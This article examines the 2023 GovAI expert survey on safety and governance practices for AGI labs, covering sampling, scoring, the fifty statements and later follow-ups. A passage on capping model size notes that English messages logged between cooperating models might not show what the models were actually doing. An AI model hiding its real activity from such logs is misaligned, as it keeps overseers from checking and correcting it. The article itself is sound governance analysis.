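# The 2023 expert survey on best practices in AGI safety and governance

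## What was the survey, and why was it run in 2023?

In spring 2023, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that began at the University of Oxford, asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to keep their work safe. The experts came from these companies, universities and civil society, and 51 of them responded to the survey's 50 short statements. On average, the respondents agreed with every statement. For 49 of the 50, more than half of those answering said they somewhat or strongly agreed.

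The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May. On 11 May, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, with the full counts of answers in an appendix. The other five authors were Markus Anderljung, David McCaffary, Lennart Heim, Emma Bluemke and Ben Garfinkel. Jonas Schuett, the lead author, now goes by Jonas Freund, and his GovAI staff page, *Jonas Freund*, lists the survey under that name.

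The people asking the questions knew the field well and had views on what the answers should be. Allan Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became independent in 2021. GovAI says its research focuses mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. Schuett, who holds a doctorate in law, had already written about risk management under the European Union's draft AI Act and about auditing language models. The survey's fifty statements include some on both risk management and audits.

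### The spring of 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarised the survey for GovAI's website in June 2023. Their summary, *New Survey*, gives as background a run of releases over the previous few months, which had put powerful AI into search engines and office software that millions of people used. The best known was GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March (Guzman 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*), six weeks before the survey opened. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. GPT-3.5, the model before it, had scored around the bottom 10%.

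Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write a shared set of safety protocols for advanced AI, which implies that the labs had no such protocols yet.

On 4 May, while the survey was still open, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the readout from the White House (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their AI systems, how to evaluate and verify the systems' safety, and how to secure them against attackers. The survey included statements closely related to all three topics. The meeting produced few specifics. Officials and executives agreed that appropriate safeguards needed more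 work, and the executives committed to keep engaging with the administration.

In Brussels, legislators were already debating what the law should require. The European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, but the rise of ChatGPT disrupted the debate in Parliament, according to the law firm Linklaters' *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act*. On 11 May, the day the survey paper appeared, two parliamentary committees adopted a text with new duties for the makers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the vote was 84 to 7 with 12 abstentions, and the duties included assessing and mitigating risks and registering in an EU database. The legal blog Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation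 Models* (2023) called these duties perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts.

### Why no agreed best practices existed

AI companies were already taking some safety measures. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to biological risk, attack the model to find its failures. It also commissioned ARC, an outside research group, to look for risky behaviors such as persuasion and long-horizon planning. But when it announced this work, OpenAI said it was still working with outside researchers to build evaluations for the dangerous capabilities of future systems.

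Publicly known safety practices often differed between AI companies. Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had a bug bounty program (payments to people who report flaws) and a plan to commission third-party audits of its models. They found no similar program or plan at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to expose its weaknesses, was common at all three. Public information suggested that none of them had any of the usual corporate risk management structures, such as a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

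Attempts to write down common rules had been partial. In 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint principles for deploying language models, which they described as a first step, according to VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs*. The effort closest to the survey was only weeks old. The Partnership on AI wrote in *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, an April 2023 post about that effort, that the AI community still had to agree on actions to reduce the risks of large models. The Partnership released its guidance on deploying models that October, and said in its *PAI Model Deployment Guidance Press Release* that some of the guidance's basic categories, such as tiers of model capability, had lacked consensus until then. General frameworks for managing risk existed, including one for AI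 from the US standards agency NIST, but Schuett and colleagues knew of no public effort to write standards specifically for AGI labs.

On 5 May, three days before the survey closed, 21 of the people invited to take it joined the authors for an online workshop, where they discussed obstacles to establishing best practices. Some of the obstacles were gaps in knowledge. There were no agreed criteria for a good model audit, or even an agreed definition of AGI, and the field changed quickly while practices take time to refine. Other obstacles came from incentives. A lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did too. Cooperation between labs might violate antitrust law, and a company that identifies and discloses a risk may create evidence for a later lawsuit against it. A survey can help with the gaps in knowledge, if only by showing experts how far they already agree, but it does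 very little to change the incentives.

### From experiment to law

Schuett and colleagues placed their survey within a four-step model of how rules for a young industry come about:

1. Companies experiment, each on its own, with ways of reducing risk.
2. Best practices emerge from those experiments.
3. Standard-setting bodies adopt the best practices as formal standards.
4. Legislators codify them in law.

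The authors meant the survey to help with the second step. Third-party model audits are an example of how the sequence might run. OpenAI had announced in spring 2023 that it would try them. If experts came to agree that every lab should commission such audits, a standards body could then specify what a proper audit involves, and a legislature could eventually forbid the release of a powerful model without one. If standards bodies and legislatures knew which ideas already had broad support, they would know which details to work out first.

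Events were already departing from this model. Members of the European Parliament were writing legal duties for foundation models before any best practices had settled. European standards bodies were drafting standards to fill in the AI Act's provision on risk management, so in that case the law was shaping the standards. The authors do not seem to have treated the order as strict. They offered their findings at the same time to companies, as a checklist for finding gaps in their own practices, to regulators choosing what to require, and to standards bodies. According to GovAI's staff page, one of the authors, Markus Anderljung, later became a vice-chair drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help companies comply with the Act.

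The word "best" is also a problem, because it normally implies a track record, and many of the fifty practices had none in 2023. For example, no lab could show from past cases that pausing training runs after finding dangerous capabilities had helped. The survey could only collect informed opinion about what companies ought to do. This produced a useful list of candidates for best practice, but did not test whether they work.

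### What the terms meant

The survey defined AGI as AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide range of mental tasks. The definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be or whose performance counts.

The survey defined "AGI labs" primarily as organizations with the stated goal of building AGI, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The definition also covered companies such as Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research, for example training very large general-purpose models.

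A practice meant an internal policy, process or organizational structure at one of these companies, intended to reduce risk from its AI systems. The questions therefore focused on the conduct of companies rather than what governments should do, although a few practices, such as registering large training runs with a state authority, also require a government to take part.

### How the scoring worked

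Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale, which the authors scored from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, with 0 for a neutral answer. They could also choose "I don't know". Everyone had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20, so the number of answers varies.

The authors summarized the answers in two ways. *Mean agreement* is the average rating, excluding "I don't know" answers. *Total agreement* is the share of people answering a statement who somewhat or strongly agreed with it, with "I don't know" answers counted in the denominator. This difference changes how some results look, most clearly for the optional statement that AGI labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, which 38 people answered.

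| Answer | Score | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | −2 | 1 |
| Somewhat disagree | −1 | 4 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 11 |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 12 |
| Strongly agree | 2 | 4 |
| I don't know | none | 6 |

Multiplying each score by the number of people who gave it and adding the results gives −2 − 4 + 0 + 12 + 8 = 14. Thirty-two people gave a rating, so mean agreement is 14/32, or 0.44. Total agreement is 42.1%, because 12 + 4 = 16 of the 38 people who answered agreed. This is the only one of the fifty statements that fell short of a majority. Excluding the six who didn't know would raise the share to 16 of 32, which is exactly half and still not a majority.

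The example also shows that "agreed on average" is a weak standard, because any mean above zero meets it. A mean of 0.44 is slightly closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat agree".

Total agreement counts "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" as the same. For example, 47 of 51 respondents (92.2%) agreed that labs should deploy powerful models in stages, and the same number agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But 38 people agreed strongly about pausing and only 25 about staged deployment. The mean reflects that difference (1.61 for pausing and 1.33 for staged deployment), but using it means assuming that the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" is as large as the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", which nobody can check from the answers.

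The mean does not show how many respondents had no opinion. Registering large training runs with a state authority and adopting a formal framework for enterprise risk management (a company-wide system for handling risk) have nearly the same mean, 1.06 and 1.00, but total agreement was 78.4% for registration and 56.9% for risk management. The main reason for the gap is that 13 of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know" about risk management, compared with two for registration. The authors suspected that many of the 13 did not know what the term meant.

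## Who answered, and how were they chosen?

Schuett and colleagues compiled the survey list by hand. They wanted people with a record in AGI safety and governance, a young field with few people in it. That makes it less surprising that so many respondents had no opinion on enterprise risk management, which is routine at banks and other large companies.

### How the authors built the list

The researchers first chose sectors: AGI labs, academia, civil society (nonprofits and think tanks), and a catch-all group of government, consulting firms and other tech companies. They then picked organizations within each sector and experts within each organization. Finally, they added individuals from outside those organizations.

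The survey team judged expertise indirectly, from the number, quality and relevance of a person's publications and the person's role at a relevant organization. They also considered whether the person was likely to be available and willing. The paper gives no cut-offs for these criteria, so another team could follow the same four steps and choose a quite different group of 92 people.

The survey used a purposive sample, which means the researchers chose people for their relevant knowledge instead of drawing them at random. A random draw requires a list of the whole population, and nobody keeps such a list of AGI safety experts.

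### From 92 invitations to 51 answers

The authors emailed everyone on the list an invitation and a reminder through Qualtrics, an online survey tool. They also invited the whole list to the 5 May workshop, where they reminded attendees to fill in the survey. Some people may therefore have answered just after an hour's discussion with the authors, though this is unlikely to have changed many minds. In the survey's last three days, the authors sent more emails, partly in case spam filters had caught the earlier ones. In total, 51 people (55.4% of the list) answered, a high rate compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers.

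Forty-one of the 92 people on the list did not answer, and the authors concede that those who did may not be typical of the whole group. This matters little for the most popular practices. For example, 50 of the 51 respondents supported third-party model audits. If all 41 of the others had disagreed, supporters would still make up 50 of 92, or 54%. Any statement with at least 47 supporters would keep its majority in this worst case, and 16 of the 50 statements have that many. None of the 20 optional statements do, because at most 39 people answered any one of them.

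Respondents answered anonymously. The authors collected names and affiliations in a separate form from the ratings, and told respondents in advance that they would not publish anyone's demographic details or written comments. This presumably let people answer more frankly when the questions were about their own employers. Because the demographic details are unpublished, outsiders can check the overall ratings against the published data but cannot redo the comparison between sectors.

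### Where the respondents worked

Each respondent could choose more than one sector, and the 51 people made 57 choices between them.

| Sector chosen | People | Share of 57 choices | Share of 51 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI lab | 25 | 43.9% | 49.0% |
| Academia | 13 | 22.8% | 25.5% |
| Nonprofit organization | 7 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Think tank | 6 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Other tech company | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
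| Consulting firm | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Other | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Government | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Prefer not to say | 3 | 5.3% | 5.9% |

The paper reports only the percentages of sector choices and mislabels them as shares of the total sample. Lab employees made up 43.9% of the choices but 49% of the respondents. Three respondents did not disclose their sector, and lab employees were 25 of the other 48, just over half.

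The paper counts 13 respondents from civil society by adding the nonprofit and think tank rows, but its tables of ratings by sector list only 11 people from civil society and 11 from academia. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is probably due to people who chose two sectors.

According to the paper, the final sample represented all the sectors chosen at the start, but only because the survey grouped government with consulting firms and other tech companies. No respondent said they worked in government, although several statements were about labs registering training runs with a state authority or notifying one before a release. The survey therefore doesn't show whether officials would want those notices or could use them.

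### The 33 people who gave their names

Thirty-three respondents agreed, after filling in the survey and without seeing the manuscript, to have their names published. Being listed therefore does not mean that they endorse the paper. No respondent answered on behalf of an employer.

Eleven of the 33 list Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Two of them, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, had recently written about the strategy of the company's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. One respondent, Jason Clinton, lists Anthropic. Nobody lists OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta.

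OpenAI staff may have answered the survey without giving their names. Twenty-five respondents said they worked at an AGI lab, but only 12 of the named respondents list such an employer. Most or all of the other 13 must be among the 18 people who did not give their names, and any number of those 13 could work at OpenAI. Google DeepMind employees could make up anywhere from 11 to 24 of the 25 lab respondents, so the list of named respondents doesn't show whether "the labs" in this survey means several companies or mostly one. The list does suggest that lab employees were less willing to be named, since about half of them gave their names, compared with roughly 21 of the other 26 respondents.

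The rest of the list is mostly people from universities, think tanks and foundations that study AI risk. Four give Oxford as their affiliation, and two give research centers at Cambridge. Two more work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, and a third, Carl Shulman, is listed as an adviser to it in Schuett and colleagues' summary on GovAI's website. All the organizations on the list are headquartered in Britain or North America, although the authors also offered their findings to European Union legislators.

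Some respondents had close ties to the people running the survey. Robert Trager lists GovAI itself as his affiliation, and its founder, Allan Dafoe, had moved to Google DeepMind. According to the paper's bibliography, five named respondents (Dafoe, Shahar Avin, Gillian Hadfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Andrew Trask) had worked on the report *Toward trustworthy AI development* (2020) with two of the survey's authors, Anderljung and Bluemke, and dozens of other people. Hannah Rose Kirk, another respondent, had written *Auditing large language models* (2023) with Schuett and two others. The survey drew on that paper for its statement about audits of a lab's governance, so at least one respondent could rate an idea she had helped to propose.

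These ties fit the authors' admission that the list was "likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team". Such ties are normal in a small field, though, and people who write together can still disagree.

### What a purposive sample can support

*Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines probability sampling as sampling in which every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. Those known chances are why pollsters can generalize from a random sample. Nobody knows what chance a given AI expert had of being among the 92, so the same justification doesn't apply to this survey.

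A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research concluded that researchers can sometimes generalize from samples that are not random, but only with a theoretical basis and explicit assumptions about how the sample relates to the population (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013, *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*). Schuett and colleagues offer little of this beyond their belief that the sample is "authoritative". They print a 95% confidence interval around each mean rating. These intervals show how far the averages might move by chance if the 51 people were a random draw from some larger group, but they do not cover error from the choice of whom to invite.

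Picking people by sector doesn't solve this. Baker and colleagues give an example from 1929, when the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani described a sample chosen so that its averages matched the whole country's on seven characteristics. Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern sampling theory, pointed out in 1934 that the match was often poor on other characteristics. The four steps of the AGI survey likewise ensured that it included some academics, but they may not think like the academics left off the list.

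A high response rate doesn't remove selection bias either. AAPOR (2023), in a training presentation, describes selection bias as a difference between the part of a population that a sample contains and the part it misses. Even if all 92 people had answered, the survey would still have missed the views of any experts the authors had overlooked.

The number of respondents is much less of a worry. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* reports practitioners' view that a panel needs at least six experts and that the benefit of adding more diminishes beyond twelve. The mix of experts matters more. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, acknowledges that the combination and type of experts almost certainly affected its outcome.

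So the survey can show that well-informed people, including many at the labs, supported a given practice in 2023. It can also show which practices the group favored more than others, which helps in deciding what to work on next. It can't support a claim such as "98% of AI experts want third-party audits". Bailey and Brick quote similar guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget, which typically limits such samples to research or exploratory purposes.

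Bailey and Brick allow that a sample of this kind might be enough in one case, when the researcher already knows that the population is very uniform on the question. If AI experts all had similar views about safety practices, almost any 51 of them would do. But the purpose of the survey was to find out how far they agreed, so their agreement could not be assumed.

### Were the respondents too safety-minded?

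Schuett and colleagues raised many of these problems themselves. They said they had probably missed leading experts, and that deciding who counted as one was subjective. They suggested that future surveys include more junior people, researchers in safety engineering and organization studies, and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The researchers argued that a sample of 51 was less worrying than it looked, because the field was small and their 92 invitees included a large number of its leading experts. They also saw advantages in asking people with a track record on the subject.

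This defense is convincing if "the field" means AGI safety and governance. People who had worked on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities were the right people to ask about those evaluations, and there were not many of them in 2023. The defense is much weaker for practices that labs would borrow from other industries, such as chief risk officers, internal audit teams and the reporting of near misses. People who have run those systems elsewhere know how they fail. The sample did not include them, which would explain the many "I don't know" answers on enterprise risk management.

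The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. Both evaluators rated it highly, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* by Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), who managed the process and disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. However, *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists the possible over-representation of safety-minded respondents as a key limitation. The evaluator was particularly concerned that more than 40% of respondents had ties to AGI labs, as quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* by Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025).

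The worry seems right, but the share of lab employees is weak evidence for it. Labs also employ engineers and salespeople who may find safety rules a nuisance, and a sample full of them would lean the other way. The better evidence is the selection rule, which favored people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that research on catastrophic risk and alignment often meets with skepticism, even from experts. An AI researcher who thought the subject overblown would have been unlikely to publish on it, and so unlikely to be invited.

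The authors could have deliberately looked for people who were likely to object. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview project, chose participants partly for their diverse opinions and backgrounds. Like the survey's sample, its sample was unrepresentative and favored people who were easy to track down. But agreement is better evidence of a consensus when the sample includes people who are likely to object. A common criticism among the project's interviewees was that the AI safety movement is too insular.

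Over-representation of safety-minded people would push the ratings up, and the wording of the questions may have done so too, but the 51 answers aren't enough to calculate by how much. The first Unjournal evaluation credits the paper with finding support across "AGI labs, governments, and civil society", though nobody from a government is recorded as having answered. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues recommended a larger and more comprehensive sample, chosen more systematically. Reinstein made a similar recommendation in August 2025, calling for a follow-up survey that takes the selection of respondents more seriously.

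## What was on the list of fifty practices, and what was left off?

Schuett and colleagues chose their fifty statements by judgment, as they did their experts, and published no rule for what to include. Some statements describe what individual labs were already doing in 2023, such as the risk assessments OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done before releasing some models. Others came from announced plans, such as OpenAI's plan for outside audits. They also took proposals from the research literature, including auditing a lab's governance and reporting accidents to a shared database, and added ideas from discussions with experts and colleagues. Apart from a few examples like these, they don't say where each statement came from or which ideas they considered and dropped.

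An Unjournal evaluator, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*, asked for explicit criteria for including and excluding statements. The evaluator worried about selection bias. If some statements describe what labs already do, it is no surprise that lab employees agree with them.

This worry applies to some practices more than others. The leading labs already used red teams, so their staff had little reason to object to the practice. But none of these labs was known to have a board risk committee or an internal audit team, and the authors found no public information on whether labs assessed risks before training a model or had emergency response plans. Lab employees who supported these practices were therefore going beyond what their employers were known to do.

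### What the fifty statements covered

After the survey, the authors grouped the statements into eight areas to make their discussion easier to read. Respondents never saw these headings. The discussion leaves out two of the fifty statements, which concern publishing the results of internal risk assessments and of outside scrutiny. The table below lists those two under communication, where they seem to belong.

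| Area | Statements | Of which optional | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 8 | 1 | Pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities; track copies of model weights |
| Deployment | 8 | 3 | Release powerful models in stages; screen customers |
| Post-deployment | 4 | 1 | Monitor how people use a system; practice an emergency plan |
| Risk management | 6 | 2 | Assess risks before training; set up a board risk committee |
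| External scrutiny | 7 | 2 | Hire external red teams; give independent researchers access |
| Information security | 6 | 4 | Protect against espionage; require two people for critical decisions |
| Communication | 10 | 6 | Review research for possible harms before publishing it; avoid hype |
| Other | 1 | 1 | Run background checks on directors and key staff |

The development statements are about what labs do while they build a model. One of them, "tracking model weights", was that labs should have a system intended to track every copy of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who gets a copy of them can run the model without the lab's permission.

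Know-your-customer screening, one of the deployment statements, comes from banking, where firms check a client's identity before opening an account. An AI lab would do the same before letting someone use a powerful model. OpenAI already listed this among its recommended safety practices. Under another deployment statement, a lab should treat internal use of a new model, such as staff using it to write code, much like a public release and assess the risks first.

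After releasing a model, labs should monitor how people use it and how it affects society, keep testing it for dangerous capabilities, and report accidents and near misses. They should also have an emergency plan and practice it. The plan might include switching a system off, overriding its outputs or restricting access to it.

Three of the risk management statements recommend roles that are common at banks. A chief risk officer is a senior executive responsible for managing risk. A board risk committee is a permanent group of directors who oversee how the company manages risk. An internal audit team checks whether the company's arrangements work, and it reports to the board so that executives can't suppress its findings. A company could have a chief risk officer without the other two, but then nobody independent of management would check that officer's work.

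Besides the outside audits and red teams already described, the practices on external scrutiny include looser forms of access. One is letting researchers from rival labs examine a powerful model before release. Another is giving independent researchers access to released models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the lab's own servers.

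In information security, dual control means that at least two people must make any critical decision, such as changing the training data or putting a model into production. This protects against malicious employees and one person's ordinary mistakes. The most demanding security statement was that a lab's defenses should grow with the capabilities of its models until they match or exceed those of intelligence agencies.

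Some of the communication statements would have labs tell the public more, for example about their strategy for making AI safe or how they make high-stakes decisions. Others would have them hold back, by avoiding hype and by reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it. Such reviews matter because published research can be dangerous even if nobody releases the model. The paper's example is research on AI for drug discovery, which someone could misuse to design biochemical weapons.

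The one statement under "other" was that labs should run rigorous background checks before appointing directors, senior executives and key employees. The paper's methods section lists "culture" among the areas the statements covered, but none of the fifty is plainly about a lab's culture.

The list also contains slightly fewer than fifty distinct practices, because some statements overlap. Risk assessment before deployment has its own statement and is also the main requirement in the statements on model updates and internal use. Someone who thinks such assessments are worthwhile would probably agree with all three. The authors deliberately kept the statements general, and they suspect that this raised agreement.

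### Who skipped the optional statements

The paper doesn't explain why 20 of the statements were optional, but it does say that the survey's length limited how many practices could be included, so the aim was presumably to avoid putting busy people off. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all fifty. The appendix marks only 19 statements as optional. The twentieth is evidently the one on chief risk officers, since only 38 people answered it.

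Between 36 and 39 people answered each optional statement. About a dozen people probably skipped all or nearly all of the optional statements. If people had skipped individual statements independently of one another, the numbers would have varied much more.

Ten of the 16 statements on information security and communication were optional, but only one of the eight on development was. So the survey's findings about security and communication depend more heavily on the three-quarters of respondents who continued to the optional statements.

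Respondents from AGI labs were more likely than others to continue to the optional statements. For every statement, the appendix gives the number of ratings from the 25 lab respondents and the 22 others, but these numbers appear to leave out anyone who chose "I don't know". For most optional statements, a low number could therefore mean that people skipped the statement or that they gave that answer. Nobody chose "I don't know" for three of the optional statements, so a low number for those means that people skipped them.

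| Optional statement | Lab respondents who answered (of 25) | Others who answered (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Have a plan for security incidents | 22 (88%) | 14 (64%) |
| Test for dangerous capabilities after deployment | 21 (84%) | 13 (59%) |
| Protect against espionage | 22 (88%) | 13 (59%) |

The same people probably skipped all three statements, so these three rows are not separate pieces of evidence. The groups are also small. Even if a person's employer made no difference to skipping, a lead for the labs as large as the one in the first row would turn up about one time in twenty, so the pattern is suggestive but not certain. If a dozen people really did skip the whole set, the gap probably has more to do with time and patience than with the content of the statements.

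The skipping affects the averages because lab employees were 49% of all respondents but 56% of those who answered the statement on security incidents (22 of 39). An average rating for an optional practice therefore leans slightly further toward the labs' views than one for a required practice. The appendix table that splits respondents into labs, academia and civil society is probably unsuitable for checking this. It lists 25 lab respondents for every statement, even those some of them skipped, so it seems to show group sizes rather than the number of answers.

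### What respondents said was missing

At the end of the survey, respondents could name important practices missing from the list. They suggested another fifty, by the authors' count. The authors reworded each suggestion to protect anonymity and to match the "AGI labs should" form of the original statements.

Nobody rated these suggestions, so there's no way to know how many of the 51 respondents would have supported them. Two respondents proposed merge-and-assist clauses, and two proposed some kind of internal review board. Each of the other suggestions came from one person.

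A merge-and-assist clause is a lab's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that is close to building AGI and takes safety seriously. OpenAI made this promise in its 2018 charter, which gave as an example of a trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The promise is meant to prevent a final race in which every lab cuts corners for fear that a less careful one will win. Participants at the authors' workshop named this fear as an obstacle to best practices. But it would be hard to hold a lab to the promise, because the lab would decide whether a rival was close enough, and careful enough, to deserve its help.

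The suggestion of an internal review board includes no further detail. The name resembles that of the institutional review boards that approve research on human subjects at universities, so the respondents may have meant a body that could refuse permission for a project. The original fifty practices included an internal review, but only of research a lab was about to publish.

The authors take the suggestions as a sign that their fifty practices would not be enough for good governance. That is probably right, although the number of suggestions exaggerates how much was missing. Two nearly identical suggestions would have labs build realistic models of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and one adds that labs might publish them. Others refine statements already on the list, as the authors acknowledge. For example, one respondent wanted labs to register large training runs along with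 the computing power, the data and the number of parameters (weights). The authors also don't say how many people made suggestions, so a few respondents may have written most of them.

Some of the suggestions point to real gaps, most clearly the lack of public participation. Under the original statements, a lab would decide how much risk to take in developing AGI and then publish its view. Respondents proposed that labs involve the public in deciding what level of risk is acceptable, for instance through citizen assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to deliberate on a policy question. This would change who makes the decision, while publishing the lab's view would not.

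Several respondents raised the balance between profit and public benefit. The original list covered in some detail how a board should oversee risk, but not whose interests the board should serve. One suggestion was an independent board with technical expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put benefits to society above profit and shareholder value. Another was that labs should protect themselves against lawsuits for giving up profit to benefit society. A board with such a mandate could do little if shareholders could sue whenever it acted on it.

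Caps on model size would go further than anything on the original list. The closest statement there was that labs should increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually, which limits how fast models grow but not how large they eventually get. Three consecutive suggestions look like parts of one proposal. Labs would consider capping the size of models, would have to build systems from groups of capped models instead of one ever-larger model, and would have the models in a group communicate in English, keeping logs to analyze if something went wrong. People can read English messages between models, whereas the calculations inside a large model are much harder to interpret. The proposal assumes that the messages would show what the models were actually doing, which they might not.

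A few respondents wanted labs to make predictions that others could check. Their suggestions included public forecasts of how often AI would cause harmful incidents and an annual report comparing the predicted and actual effects of a lab's work. Practices like these would start to build the track record that was missing in 2023.

Other suggestions addressed harms that AI companies could already be causing. Labs would disclose where their training data came from, the labor practices behind it, and the environmental impact of building and running large systems. None of the original fifty statements covered these. The list, like the choice of experts, leaned toward AGI safety. A team more concerned with labor or the environment would have written a noticeably different list, and might have found just as much agreement.

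### Whistleblowers, automated research and AI welfare since 2023

Three ideas, each suggested by a single respondent, have since become law or company practice, at least in part. Being left off the original list, or being suggested by only one person, was therefore a poor guide to how much attention an idea would get later.

One idea missing from the original list was that labs should adequately protect whistleblowers. The list did say that labs should report accidents and near misses, but that relies on the company being willing to report them. California has since passed a law for cases where the company is unwilling, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety, and the largest developers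 must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This special protection covers only people whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Another respondent proposed that labs track and report how well their models can automate AI research and development. The worry is that AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress until people no longer have time to catch problems. The closest statement on the original list was about internal use of models, with writing code as an example.

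By late 2026 Anthropic was doing something close to what the respondent had proposed. It published a risk report in August with a section on automated research, and it invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Lorica also notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

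The 2023 suggestion did not address the risk that the details in this kind of reporting could help competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

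The outside review was still useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public probably wouldn't have learned of that doubt if Anthropic had only reported on itself. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani report that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It also depends on companies being willing to give it that access.

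The third idea was that labs should limit potential harms to AI systems, in case they are sentient or deserve moral consideration. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless abuse of its models, which took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, may end extreme conversations in two of the company's products. The ban does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback or research on models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as saying the ban applies only to extreme cases in which users "repeatedly act cruelly toward our models" for no discernible purpose.

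Anthropic is still examining whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The ban is a precaution in the meantime, and it places little burden on customers because few have any reason to break it. The respondent's suggestion was broader. If AI systems can be harmed, the way a company trains and tests them might matter far more than rude users do, and a rule for customers doesn't cover training or testing.

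## What did nearly everyone agree on?

The fifty original statements received 2,285 answers. Only 103 (4.5%) were "somewhat disagree" or "strongly disagree", and no statement received more than seven of these. The mean rating across the fifty statements was 1.39, a little closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues report that, for the average practice, 85.2% of those who answered agreed and 4.6% disagreed. The rest were neutral or chose "I don't know".

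On each of 28 of the 50 statements, more than half of those who answered strongly agreed. Another six statements were one person short of a majority. Three of the six were that labs should have a chief risk officer, run background checks, and publish the results of outside scrutiny, and 19 of 38 people strongly agreed with each.

### Two different 98% figures

The summary by Schuett and colleagues on GovAI's website uses the figure 98% in two ways. A majority of respondents agreed with 98% of the practices (49 of 50), and 98% of respondents (50 of 51) agreed with certain practices. Only seven statements had support from 50 of the 51 respondents.

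There were also seven statements with which nobody disagreed. Only three statements are on both lists.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Safety restrictions | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both |
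| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 of 51 agreed |
| Red teaming | 42 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 of 51 agreed |
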